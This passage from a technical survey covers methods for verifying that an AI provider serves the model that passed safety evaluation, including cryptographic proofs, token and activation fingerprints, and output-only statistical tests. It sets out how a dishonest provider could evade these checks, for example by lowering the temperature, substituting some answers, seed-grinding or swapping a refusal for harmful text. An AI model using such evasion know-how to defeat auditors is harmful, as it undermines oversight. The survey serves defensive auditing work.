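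As with Sable, the proof applies only to the integer model. An early integer version of TinyLlama stored some of its main intermediate values in 12 bits and produced nonsense, but a proof that it had run correctly could still have been valid. After Lim and Yong increased the precision to about 24 bits, the integer model's most likely token matched the floating-point model's at about 85% of positions in their test.

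Anchuri and colleagues reduce the computation much further by checking individual activations. The provider commits to all of them, and the verifier picks a random output value, then one of the values that went into it, and so on back to the input, recomputing each one. They found that the differences between a replaced model and the original mostly appear in the late layers, so a simpler test of isolated activations would often miss the replacement. Making a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the formal guarantee covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially from the original's, which probably excludes a lightly quantised copy.

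### FlashProve-Next: native floating point with a tolerance

FlashProve-Next, by an independent researcher, is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve. Like TAO, it checks each selected operation from its recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one operation to the next. The provider can keep its usual 16-, 8- or 4-bit formats. In calibration runs on five models, it wrongly rejected none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and expert layers.

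A proof supports the claims that less than a fraction σ of the compute went to operations whose results fell outside the rounding limits, and that less than a fraction ρ of the generated tokens broke the sampling rule. Both fractions are 0.5 by default. The full version draws 105 samples from each of three groups of checks. If half of a group is bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss the bad half is 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³². The chance has to be this small because a provider could make a huge number of attempts and submit only one that passes. The 450-second test used fewer samples because an outside source supplied the random seed, which limits such retries.

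The default settings are suited to detecting large savings. When a provider quantised all matrix products, operations accounting for 68.1% of the computation were outside the limits, and this rose to 100% once Song also counted connected operations. But a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This is a serious weakness for anyone relying on a safety evaluation, since changing a few words can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Lowering both fractions to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove, and a provider could still change almost one token in ten.

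A provider could skip the parts of attention that contribute less than the rounding error, which would change each operation's result too little to detect. Song estimates that on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this could save up to 34–55% of Qwen3-4B's computation, or 19–37% if the proof covers one more value from the attention calculation. Song also excludes some forms of cheating designed around the system's checks.

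The results for larger models are still partial. Song proved a small development sample for Qwen3-4B and one type of check for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the relevant weights made public for the second model. The faster version used for these tests has not yet been proved to fully hide the weights.

In all three systems, the verifier needs to know that the published commitment belongs to the evaluated model. For an open-weight model, the verifier can recompute Sable's commitment from the weights. For a closed model, an evaluator could ask for proofs of the answers it receives during the safety tests. If customers later receive proofs for the same commitment, their answers come from the same weights, within the tolerance the proof system allows.

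## Comparing tokens and activations with a trusted run

A verifier that has the evaluated weights can check a provider without a cryptographic proof by running the provider's text through the evaluated model on its own hardware and measuring how far the provider's tokens or activations are from its own. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model. The provider keeps its usual 16-bit software, and the verifier doesn't need to know the batch sizes or kernels. The result is statistical evidence, so it usually takes many tokens to reach a conclusion.

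### Replaying the random choice

At any temperature above zero, two runs would usually give different text even if computers never rounded, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Token-DiFR, a method developed by Karvonen and colleagues, removes this difference by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. It works in four steps:

1. The provider receives a prompt and a seed, generates an answer as usual and returns the text.
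2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its reference run in a single pass, which gives it the logits at every position. Reading a text this way often has three to five times the throughput of generating it.
3. At each position, the verifier generates the same random noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one it would have picked.
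4. The verifier calculates how far the provider's token falls behind that total.

If v is the verifier's choice, c the token that the provider claims to have sampled, ℓ a logit, g the noise and T the temperature, the score for one token is

δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

Suppose the verifier gets these numbers at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
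| B | 4.10 | 1.18 | 5.28 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

If the provider claims A, the score is 0. If it claims B, the score is 0.02. Rounding could easily explain that score, since Cooper and colleagues found that a change of GPU type typically shifts the gap between the top two logits by about 0.06. If the provider claims C, the score is 2.20, about 35 times that shift.

The verifier always continues from the provider's text, so one different token doesn't disturb the scores of later ones. *MarginGate* (2026), which describes a way to make greedy decoding repeatable, reports that the top two logits were often nearly tied when batching changed a token. This is another reason to expect small scores from honest providers. The software restored identical output by rechecking only the closest decisions, which made up 18.56% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B.

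Sometimes the verifier's top-k or top-p setting excludes the provider's token. The score is then infinite, so the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum.

Honest runs also occasionally produce large scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in 10,000 scored above 1.6 to 1.9, depending on the hardware and software. This may happen when rounding pushes a token across the top-p cutoff, so that only one side considers it. With 4-bit weights, one token in 100 scored above 1.04. A single score of 2.20 is suspicious but proves little, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens before comparing them with a calibrated threshold.

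### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. They used 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. They report about a million tokens per configuration, although their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. The verifier always used vLLM on one H200 with 16-bit weights.

Five configurations were honest: the verifier's own setup, four H200s sharing the work, one A100, four A100s, and an H200 running Hugging Face's software. The other four each changed one setting, using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache (the model's memory of earlier tokens), a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

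For the two smaller models, the test detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds after 100 to 500 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache. Detection was hardest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the table below gives the AUC for that model, counting only false positive rates below 1%. A value of 0.5 still means guessing.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
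|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's main claim is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but AUC averages performance over all false positive rates. A verifier that can accept very few false positives should plan for about 1,000 tokens.

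The test needs this many tokens because most of them don't help detect a difference. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B picked the same token as the verifier 92% of the time. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched, because one token is often so much more probable than the others that the noise doesn't change which one is picked.

Testing a single answer could require more tokens than these counts. Each batch in the experiment mixed random tokens from many answers, whereas the tokens of one answer share a prompt and may deviate together. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each deviation and tried several caps on extreme scores. A well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five, but a verifier doesn't know in advance which deviation to look for, so they recommend running several versions of the test at once.

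The experiments also didn't include fine-tuned models. The quantisation results don't show whether a few thousand tokens are enough to detect that a provider has trained the model to refuse less often, which someone relying on a safety evaluation would want to know.

### Honest runs that look worse than dishonest ones

Token-DiFR missed the higher temperature for Qwen3-30B-A3B only when the honest set included several hardware setups. The same was true of a simulated bug that occasionally picked at random between the top two tokens.

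The example above shows why a wrong temperature is hard to detect. At a temperature of 1.1, the noise for A and B grows to 0.33 and about 1.30, so B wins by 5.40 to 5.33. The verifier, which uses a temperature of 1, gives B a score of only 0.02. In general, sampling at 1.1 instead of 1 can't produce a score larger than 0.1 times the difference in noise between the two tokens, unless it lets through a token that the verifier's filters exclude.

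An honest provider's hardware can produce larger scores than that. In the run at 1.1, one token in 1,000 scored above 0.21. The corresponding figure for an honest provider was 4.02 with a single A100 but only 0.75 with four, so the type of chip can't be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure whether the mixture-of-experts design or the serving software makes this model so variable.

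The Hugging Face runs, which were left out of the main honest set, were even noisier, with an average score of 0.06 compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights. When these runs were added to the honest set, the test had trouble detecting the 8-bit cache but still cleanly detected 4-bit weights. The likely reason it could still detect 4-bit weights, despite their lower average score, is that the averages leave out tokens excluded by the verifier's filters. The actual test gives those tokens the maximum score, and they made up 1.14% of the 4-bit output but only 0.24% of the Hugging Face output.

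### Cross-entropy and how to defeat it

If the provider won't share seeds, the verifier can use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that its reference run gives to the provider's token. In the example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 69%, 28% and 3%, so their cross-entropies are 0.38, 1.28 and 3.38. An honest provider would still pick C about once in 29 times, so the verifier can't object to a single C. With the shared seed, the verifier could determine that an honest provider would not have picked C here.

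Cross-entropy averaged over many tokens works reasonably well against careless providers, but it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantisation. It is better at detecting a wrong temperature, because temperature directly changes how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and it detected the higher temperature for Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed. However, cross-entropy also depends on the subject of the text. For example, a correct list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a correct list of random ones.

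A dishonest provider can lower the sampling temperature to hide quantisation from a test based on average cross-entropy. Quantising Llama 3.1 8B to 4-bit weights raised its average from 0.50 to 0.56. When Karvonen and colleagues then lowered the quantised model's temperature to 0.89, the average fell to 0.46 and detection by cross-entropy fell to nearly chance. Their detector ignores unusually low averages, but if it flagged them, a provider could match the honest average more closely with a temperature of perhaps 0.93. Lowering the temperature doesn't work against Token-DiFR. At 0.89, the quantised model still picked the verifier's token about as often as before, and its average Token-DiFR score rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05.

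A provider that substitutes only some of its answers is harder to catch this way. *API-TAIL* includes a test that counts responses with high cross-entropy. When the honest set covered a wide range of sampling settings, the test detected a provider substituting 10% of its answers in at most 13% of audits.

### An audit of five Llama hosts

At temperature zero, the noise disappears from the formula, and the score is the gap between the verifier's highest logit and the logit of the provider's token. The verifier doesn't need a seed or any cooperation from the provider. In the version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Karvonen and colleagues say that customers can already use this method on any open-weight model.

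The researchers tested it in November 2025 on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the model themselves with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights, and measured the average score for each setup. Then they sent the same 2,000 prompts to every company and scored about 500,000 tokens from each.

Groq's score was between those of the 16-bit model and the 8-bit cache, which fits the company's claim to run the model at close to 16-bit precision. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights and scored about the same as the 8-bit reference. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores.

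Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt, so their models received different text from the verifier's. This probably explains much of the difference, though Karvonen and colleagues didn't test how much. They offer no explanation for Hyperbolic. A verifier could rerun the test with the older template to see whether the remaining difference looks like quantisation.

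The verifier also has to know which company answered each request. Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter, which passes requests for one model to different hosts, to classify sentences from British party manifestos. They concluded in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that open weights and a temperature of zero don't ensure reproducible results. An audit through such a service could mix several hosts' answers in one score.

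Even with a fixed host, a good score at temperature zero is weak evidence that the provider runs the genuine model at other temperatures, because a dishonest provider could use that model only for temperature-zero requests, which are easy to check, and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Comparing activations

Activations carry more information than tokens because two runs that produce the same token still have slightly different activations. But one activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 values and takes up 8,192 bytes in a 16-bit format, so the provider sends a short summary called an activation fingerprint.

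*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the 128 largest values in the last layer's activation at every 32nd token, which are the values rounding affects least. Across 2,000 prompts, the floating-point exponents, which give each value's approximate size, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

TOPLOC uses two bytes per value, instead of the six needed to store each value with its position, because the provider sends the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. With one extra number for decoding, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token.

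The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest values. It uses the polynomial to look up the provider's values at those positions, then counts how many exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas. In 16-bit arithmetic, the provider fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 or a median above 8.

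TOPLOC made no errors in its tests. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention programs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to always praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125.

Quantisation has a much smaller effect, which the fixed threshold of 38 mismatches can miss. The threshold has to be higher than the worst honest result for any supported model, but some models vary much less. INTELLECT-1 had at most eight mismatches in one set of honest runs, so a change could add many more before the test flagged it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that 8-bit and 16-bit runs differ only slightly, and that TOPLOC may only be able to tell them apart when both sides use the same device and attention program. They didn't test a compressed cache.

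The problem is mainly the threshold, since the fingerprint contains enough information. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the TOPLOC measurements for each model and averaged the measurements over several tokens. With these changes, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights using relatively few tokens.

### Random projections

Karvonen and colleagues also propose their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider multiplies an activation a, with D values, by a random matrix P that has only k rows, all at right angles to one another. The verifier generates the same matrix from a shared seed, which is separate from the sampling seed, and applies it to its own activation â. The score is the distance between the two results:

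d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Each value in the fingerprint mixes all D values of the activation, so a change to any of them is likely to show up. The projection shrinks squared distances by a factor of about D/k. With D = 4,096 and k = 32, distances become roughly 11 times smaller, give or take about 12%. Because the shrinkage is similar for every activation, the verifier can still tell large differences from small ones. With k = 2 the shrinkage varies much more, so the verifier has to average over more tokens.

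For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR separated runs with 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly using two tokens, and runs with an 8-bit cache using 16 tokens. When only false positive rates below 1% are considered, it needed four tokens for the 4-bit weights.

The next table shows how many bytes per token the provider must send for the verifier to detect an 8-bit cache within 32 tokens, with an AUC of at least 0.999 below a 1% false positive rate. The verifier used an H200, and the calculation for Activation-DiFR assumes one byte per fingerprint value. Most of the figures are below one byte because the provider only has to fingerprint some tokens.

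| Model and provider's chip | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

The AUC figures in these experiments can be misleading. Activation-DiFR had an AUC of about 0.87 for detecting a wrong sampling seed, although the seed has no effect on how the model processes a given text. This is probably because every deviating configuration ran on a single H200, while the honest set mixed several setups, so the classifier could partly separate them by hardware. At false positive rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.51, close to chance.

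### Text that the model did not choose

An activation fingerprint shows that someone ran the evaluated model on the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any answer, run it through the evaluated model to get the activations, and send a matching fingerprint. For example, if the evaluated model refuses a request and the provider replaces the refusal with instructions for making a weapon, the activations for those instructions will still match those from the trusted run.

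Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider has little financial reason to do this, since it must run the correct model anyway and pay the same computing costs. This seems too strong, given their own estimate that reading a finished text has three to five times the throughput of generating it. If a small model generates the text at 10% of what the large model would cost, and the large model then reads it at 20–33%, the provider spends at most 43% of what an honest one would. Ong and colleagues describe the same trick and say that TOPLOC can't detect it.

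Token-DiFR would probably catch such a provider, because the small model would often choose tokens that the verifier scores well below its own choice. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where confidence matters most. The activations from a few tokens give strong evidence about the weights, and the token scores test whether the model chose those tokens.

Fingerprints also cover only part of the computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) argues that TOPLOC rechecks only one fingerprint from one layer, so an attacker who controls the activations could make harmful changes without altering the largest values. Ong and colleagues consider a related attack, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's last layer. They think this is unlikely to work because a smaller model that could do it reliably would perform about as well as the larger one, though an undertrained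 large model might be vulnerable.

One altered answer may barely change a token score averaged over 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. For example, a 100-token answer with an average score of 1 raises the average of a 10,000-token batch by only 0.01. The verifier can also score each answer separately or give more weight to extreme scores. Such weighting revealed the simulated bug within 10,000 tokens, but that bug affected 1% of all tokens and so left more evidence than one altered answer would.

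### Sharing seeds in practice

The provider must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the output. If a harmful first word has a probability of 1%, about one seed in 100 will produce it, and the provider could try seeds until it finds one. The answer would then pass Token-DiFR, because the model does give that answer with that seed. Customers can prevent this by setting the seed with each request, which vLLM already allows.

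The provider could also derive the seed from the request by a fixed rule and record the seed. Alves and colleagues include the seed and the sampling rules in the operator's signed receipt, so anyone checking an answer can repeat the random choices. With logged seeds, a verifier can check a request long after the customer received the answer.

The verifier also has to know how the provider's software uses the seed. Some programs, including Hugging Face's, draw one random number between 0 and 1 instead of separate noise for every token. They divide that range into slices sized by the tokens' probabilities and pick the token whose slice contains the number. In the example above, A's slice ends at 0.687, where B's begins. If the number is 0.690, the correct choice is B, but an honest provider with slightly different rounding could pick A. The verifier therefore scores how far the number lies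 from the claimed token's slice.

Speculative decoding complicates this further. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts or replaces each token, and adds an extra one if it accepts them all. These three cases use random numbers differently, so for the usual version of the method the provider has to record which case applied to each token. The verifier also needs the draft model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test for speculative decoding but haven't tried it.

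Newer serving software may make this easier. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a way to calculate the random numbers for accepting or replacing tokens from the request's seed and the token's position, so that different GPUs can reproduce them without exchanging data. The method is meant to speed up generation, but a verifier that knows the formula and the seed could also recreate the numbers.

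For a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights could run the comparison for customers, or the developer could run it to check a cloud company that serves its model.

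## Testing from the output text alone

A verifier without the seed, log-probabilities or activations can only send prompts and read the replies. Because sampling is random, an unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the verifier has to collect many replies from the deployed and evaluated models and compare how often each kind appears. Sampling usually changes the text far more than rounding does, so running the same model on a different chip rarely affects the comparison, but slight changes to the model are also hard to detect.

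### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues collect several replies to each prompt from the service and several from a reference run with the same settings. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. This count, k, is a string kernel based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. If y and y′ are separate replies from the reference, and z and z′ separate replies from the service, the test statistic is

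MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar replies are between the two systems with how similar they are within each system. If both systems run the same model, these similarities should be about equal, so the MMD should be close to zero.

For example, suppose the reference gives "the red fox", "the red dog" and "the old fox", and the service gives "a red fox", "a red hen" and "a big fox". Each word is a token. The three pairs of reference replies share two, two and one words, which averages 1.67, and the service's pairs have the same average. The nine pairs with one reply from each system share eight words in total, an average of 0.89. The MMD is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.89, or about 1.56.

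A permutation test shows whether chance could produce such a value. The verifier mixes all six replies, divides them into two groups of three and recalculates the MMD. There are ten possible divisions, including the original. The original gives the highest value, and the next highest is 0.44. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10, which is not significant at the 5% level, even though every reply from the service starts with a different word from the reference. With four replies from each system there are 35 divisions, so the p-value could be as low as 3%. Real audits have too many divisions to try them all, so they use a random sample of them. They also compare only replies to the same prompt.

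Gao and colleagues tested this by having models continue 25 Wikipedia snippets for up to 50 tokens each. With ten replies per snippet and a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that add a hidden watermark to their text. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Commercial services often return characters instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder. Even so, the test always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in 75% of cases.

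An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints, each being one model offered by one company. The researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest and flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both. Perplexity failed with all four Llama models, and Amazon Bedrock failed with three. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every test. One of the researchers co-founded Together, but according to the paper reporting the audit, the company learned of the results only on publication. Two years later, these results are mainly of historical interest because providers have changed their models and software.

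### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending each prompt ten times is unusual, so a dishonest provider could look for repeated prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each of 100 prompts only once. The prompts come from real conversations, so they look like ordinary traffic. The verifier then generates 100 replies to each prompt with its own copy of the model.

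The test gives every reply a score based on how the evaluated model ranks its tokens. The most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply made up only of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and a two-token reply with ranks 1 and 3 scores 0.55. The verifier then calculates where the service's reply falls among the 100 reference replies:

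r = (number of reference replies with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100.

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 73 reference replies score lower, four are tied and U is 0.5, then r is 0.75.

If the service runs the evaluated model, its reply is simply one more draw from the same distribution, equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the values of r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that picks unlikely tokens too often would produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. It sorts the n values from lowest to highest and calculates

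ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

For example, the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replace anywhere from none to all of their replies, and averaged the test's power over this range. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions, it was 0.13 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.05 for the other two, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false positive rate. Hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90.

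The test flagged a switch from an A6000 to an A100 in only 6–9% of trials, close to its false positive rate. On live services, it flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius in 96% of trials and at Novita in 99%. A version of Gao's test flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face every time, but the cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

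The verifier needs the evaluated weights to generate and score the replies, so customers of closed models can't run the audit. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested the audit against a provider that knows how it works.

### Quantised and partly substituted models

In 2025, Cai and colleagues compared several auditing methods, including the classifiers that could not recognise 8-bit models and prompts asking a model to identify itself. The answers to these prompts often gave the model's family and developer, but were correct about its size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A provider can also defeat this method with a system prompt such as "You are LLaMA".

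They got worse results from Gao's test than Gao and colleagues had reported. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when the quantised model wrote every reply. The test worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell to about 5% when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised version. It is unclear why the two papers disagree about small models. A verifier should probably measure the test's power on the model it wants to audit instead of relying on a published figure.

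If a provider replaces a share ρ of its replies at random, the expected MMD is ρ² times what it would be with full substitution, which makes low substitution rates hard to detect. At 20% substitution, the expected MMD is only 4% as large, so the verifier would need roughly 25 times as many replies. At 10%, it is only 1% as large, and the verifier would need roughly 100 times as many.

*API-TAIL* tries to get around this by looking for individual replies that don't fit. For each token, it takes the cross-entropy s under the evaluated model and subtracts H, the average that the model's own choices would give at that position. The score for a whole reply is

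z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where σ² is the variance of s for each token. Honest differences in settings, such as a higher temperature, tend to shift the scores of all replies together. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score of the batch closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the evaluated model in 16 to 19 honest configurations.

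When the verifier accepted all these configurations, adapted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests never detected a provider that replaced 10% of 200 replies. API-TAIL detected the main substitutes in 33–100% of audits, depending on the model and settings. But it accepts 8-bit weights as honest, so it cannot enforce a claim of higher precision.

The test also failed in one case. The researchers collected replies from an older Qwen model at two hosts, using each host's default settings. The test caught 10% substitution 69% of the time with replies from one host, but never with replies from the other, which was the developer's own platform. Even at 25% substitution, it caught replies from the developer's platform only 7% of the time. The difference presumably comes from how the two hosts run the model, so a dishonest provider might be able to hide a substitute by choosing its settings.

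### Tracking log-probabilities

Where a service returns log-probabilities, a verifier can learn much more from each request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. They repeat the request several times, average the log-probability of each candidate token, and compare these averages with earlier ones:

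S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.30 to −0.34 and another's from −1.50 to −1.40, S is 0.07. A permutation test shows whether this is more than the usual fluctuation, which comes from rounding and changing batches. Random sampling does not add any noise, because the service reports the probabilities themselves.

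They tested the method on five small models, which they altered by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing weights. Its overall AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Gao's test, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the weights much less, was harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

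Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so some of the 37 may have been harmless.

The main limitation of checking log-probabilities is access. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also make such checks more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter.

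### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

A verifier that sees only text can get some of the same sensitivity by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. If their logits differ by g, the sampling formula gives the leading one a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

Suppose two candidate next tokens are tied at 50% each, and a small change to the model raises one token's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. If the prompt had one clearly favoured token, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperatures.

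Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, find such prompts by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. Low-precision logits are often exactly equal, which would almost never happen with perfect arithmetic, and changes in batching can then change which token the model picks. The method therefore relies on the same numerical noise that makes exact comparisons difficult. If a provider switched to batch-invariant kernels, the answers at temperature zero would probably stop varying, and the verifier would have to use a slightly higher temperature.

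The verifier first collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts. For each later check, it sends each prompt three more times and compares the proportions of each answer with those in the original sample. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, since an even tie gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts would each give three identical answers only about once in 1,000 checks. In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Gao's test, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost.

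The researchers found usable prompts for up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together's public change log confirmed one. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model.

Near-ties are less useful for comparing two hosts. A prompt that is tied at one host is only somewhat more likely than others to be tied at another host running the same model. A legitimate change of chip or software could also break a tie, and researchers can design inputs that distinguish types of chip. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat the method as a way to detect a change, whatever its cause.

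### What the text cannot tell apart

A text test can fail because the provider changed the model, the system prompt or the sampling settings. A very sensitive test can also fail because an honest provider ran the same model on a different chip. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even minor changes to the settings could make their test reject some models whose weights had not changed. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by providers cause text tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It instead compares which tools the model chooses, and describes these choices as largely unaffected by such prompts.

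For a safety audit, a changed system prompt may matter as much as changed weights. In three incidents in 2025, modified system prompts for xAI's Grok model reached users on X. According to xAI, rogue employees caused two of them and a bad update caused the third. A test that ignores system prompts would be better at confirming the model's identity but could miss incidents like these.

Comparing several kinds of evidence can narrow down the cause of a change. Changing the temperature alters the text but not log-probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1, so a change in the text alone points to the sampler. Chauvin and colleagues recorded a case in which the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggested a superficial change to the tokeniser. If both the text and the log-probabilities change, the verifier can run the evaluated model with different system prompts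 and settings to see whether any reproduce the service's replies. But a good match with an older system prompt would not prove that the provider uses it, since a different model could produce similar text.

### Saving a reference at evaluation time

Customers cannot run a closed model themselves, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's. Miao and colleagues do this with five simple questions, such as asking the model to choose a number or a colour, because different models tend to give different answers. With 250 requests and stored answers from the official service, they report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. The requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs they analysed. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of what a model can answer correctly. It detected all 155 substitutions it tested and wrongly rejected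 none of 16 matching services, although with so small a sample the true false positive rate could still be as high as 17%.

These comparisons show whether a reseller matches the developer's service today. The developer may have changed the model since the safety evaluation, so the verifier needs a reference from that time. Evaluators can create one by saving:

- The complete requests, including every character of the prompt, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the stated model version and the date.
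- Many replies to the same prompts, since a single reply says little about how often the model would give it.
- Log-probabilities where the service returns them, collected over several days so that they cover different servers and batch sizes.
- Some prompts with nearly tied tokens, along with the proportions of each answer. If the verifier searched for such prompts only later, it would find the ties of the deployed model, which may no longer be the evaluated one.

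Saving more replies than one test needs is worthwhile because it may be impossible to collect more from the evaluated model later. If the model picks "blue" half the time, 50 saved answers give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Sending more requests to the deployed model cannot reduce the uncertainty in the comparison below that. With 1,000 saved answers, this limit falls to 1.6 points.

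Gao's test, the simple-choice test, log-probability tracking and near-tied prompts can work from saved text and log-probabilities alone. Zhu's test, API-TAIL and Token-DiFR have to run new text through the evaluated model, so someone, perhaps the developer or an official body, has to keep a copy of its weights.

The current date can also cause a mismatch if the prompt template inserts it, as Llama 3.2's does, and the customer of a closed service may not know that it is there. Repeating the requests on several days during the evaluation would at least show how much the replies normally vary.

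The provider may have seen the saved prompts, since the evaluator had to send them to the model. It could later recognise them and answer with an archived copy of the evaluated model. Using ordinary-looking prompts, each in only one audit, makes this harder. A collection of 1,000 prompts would last 40 audits of 25 prompts each. Evaluators can also publish a hash of the whole collection when they make it. This lets them prove later that they haven't altered the reference, without revealing the prompts they still plan to use.

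## Identifying the chip and software from numerical traces

A verifier can detect a quantised model more easily if it knows which chip and software the provider uses, but it can't rely on the provider to report them truthfully. It can check the provider's claims using rounding errors, because these depend on the chip and software in a repeatable way.

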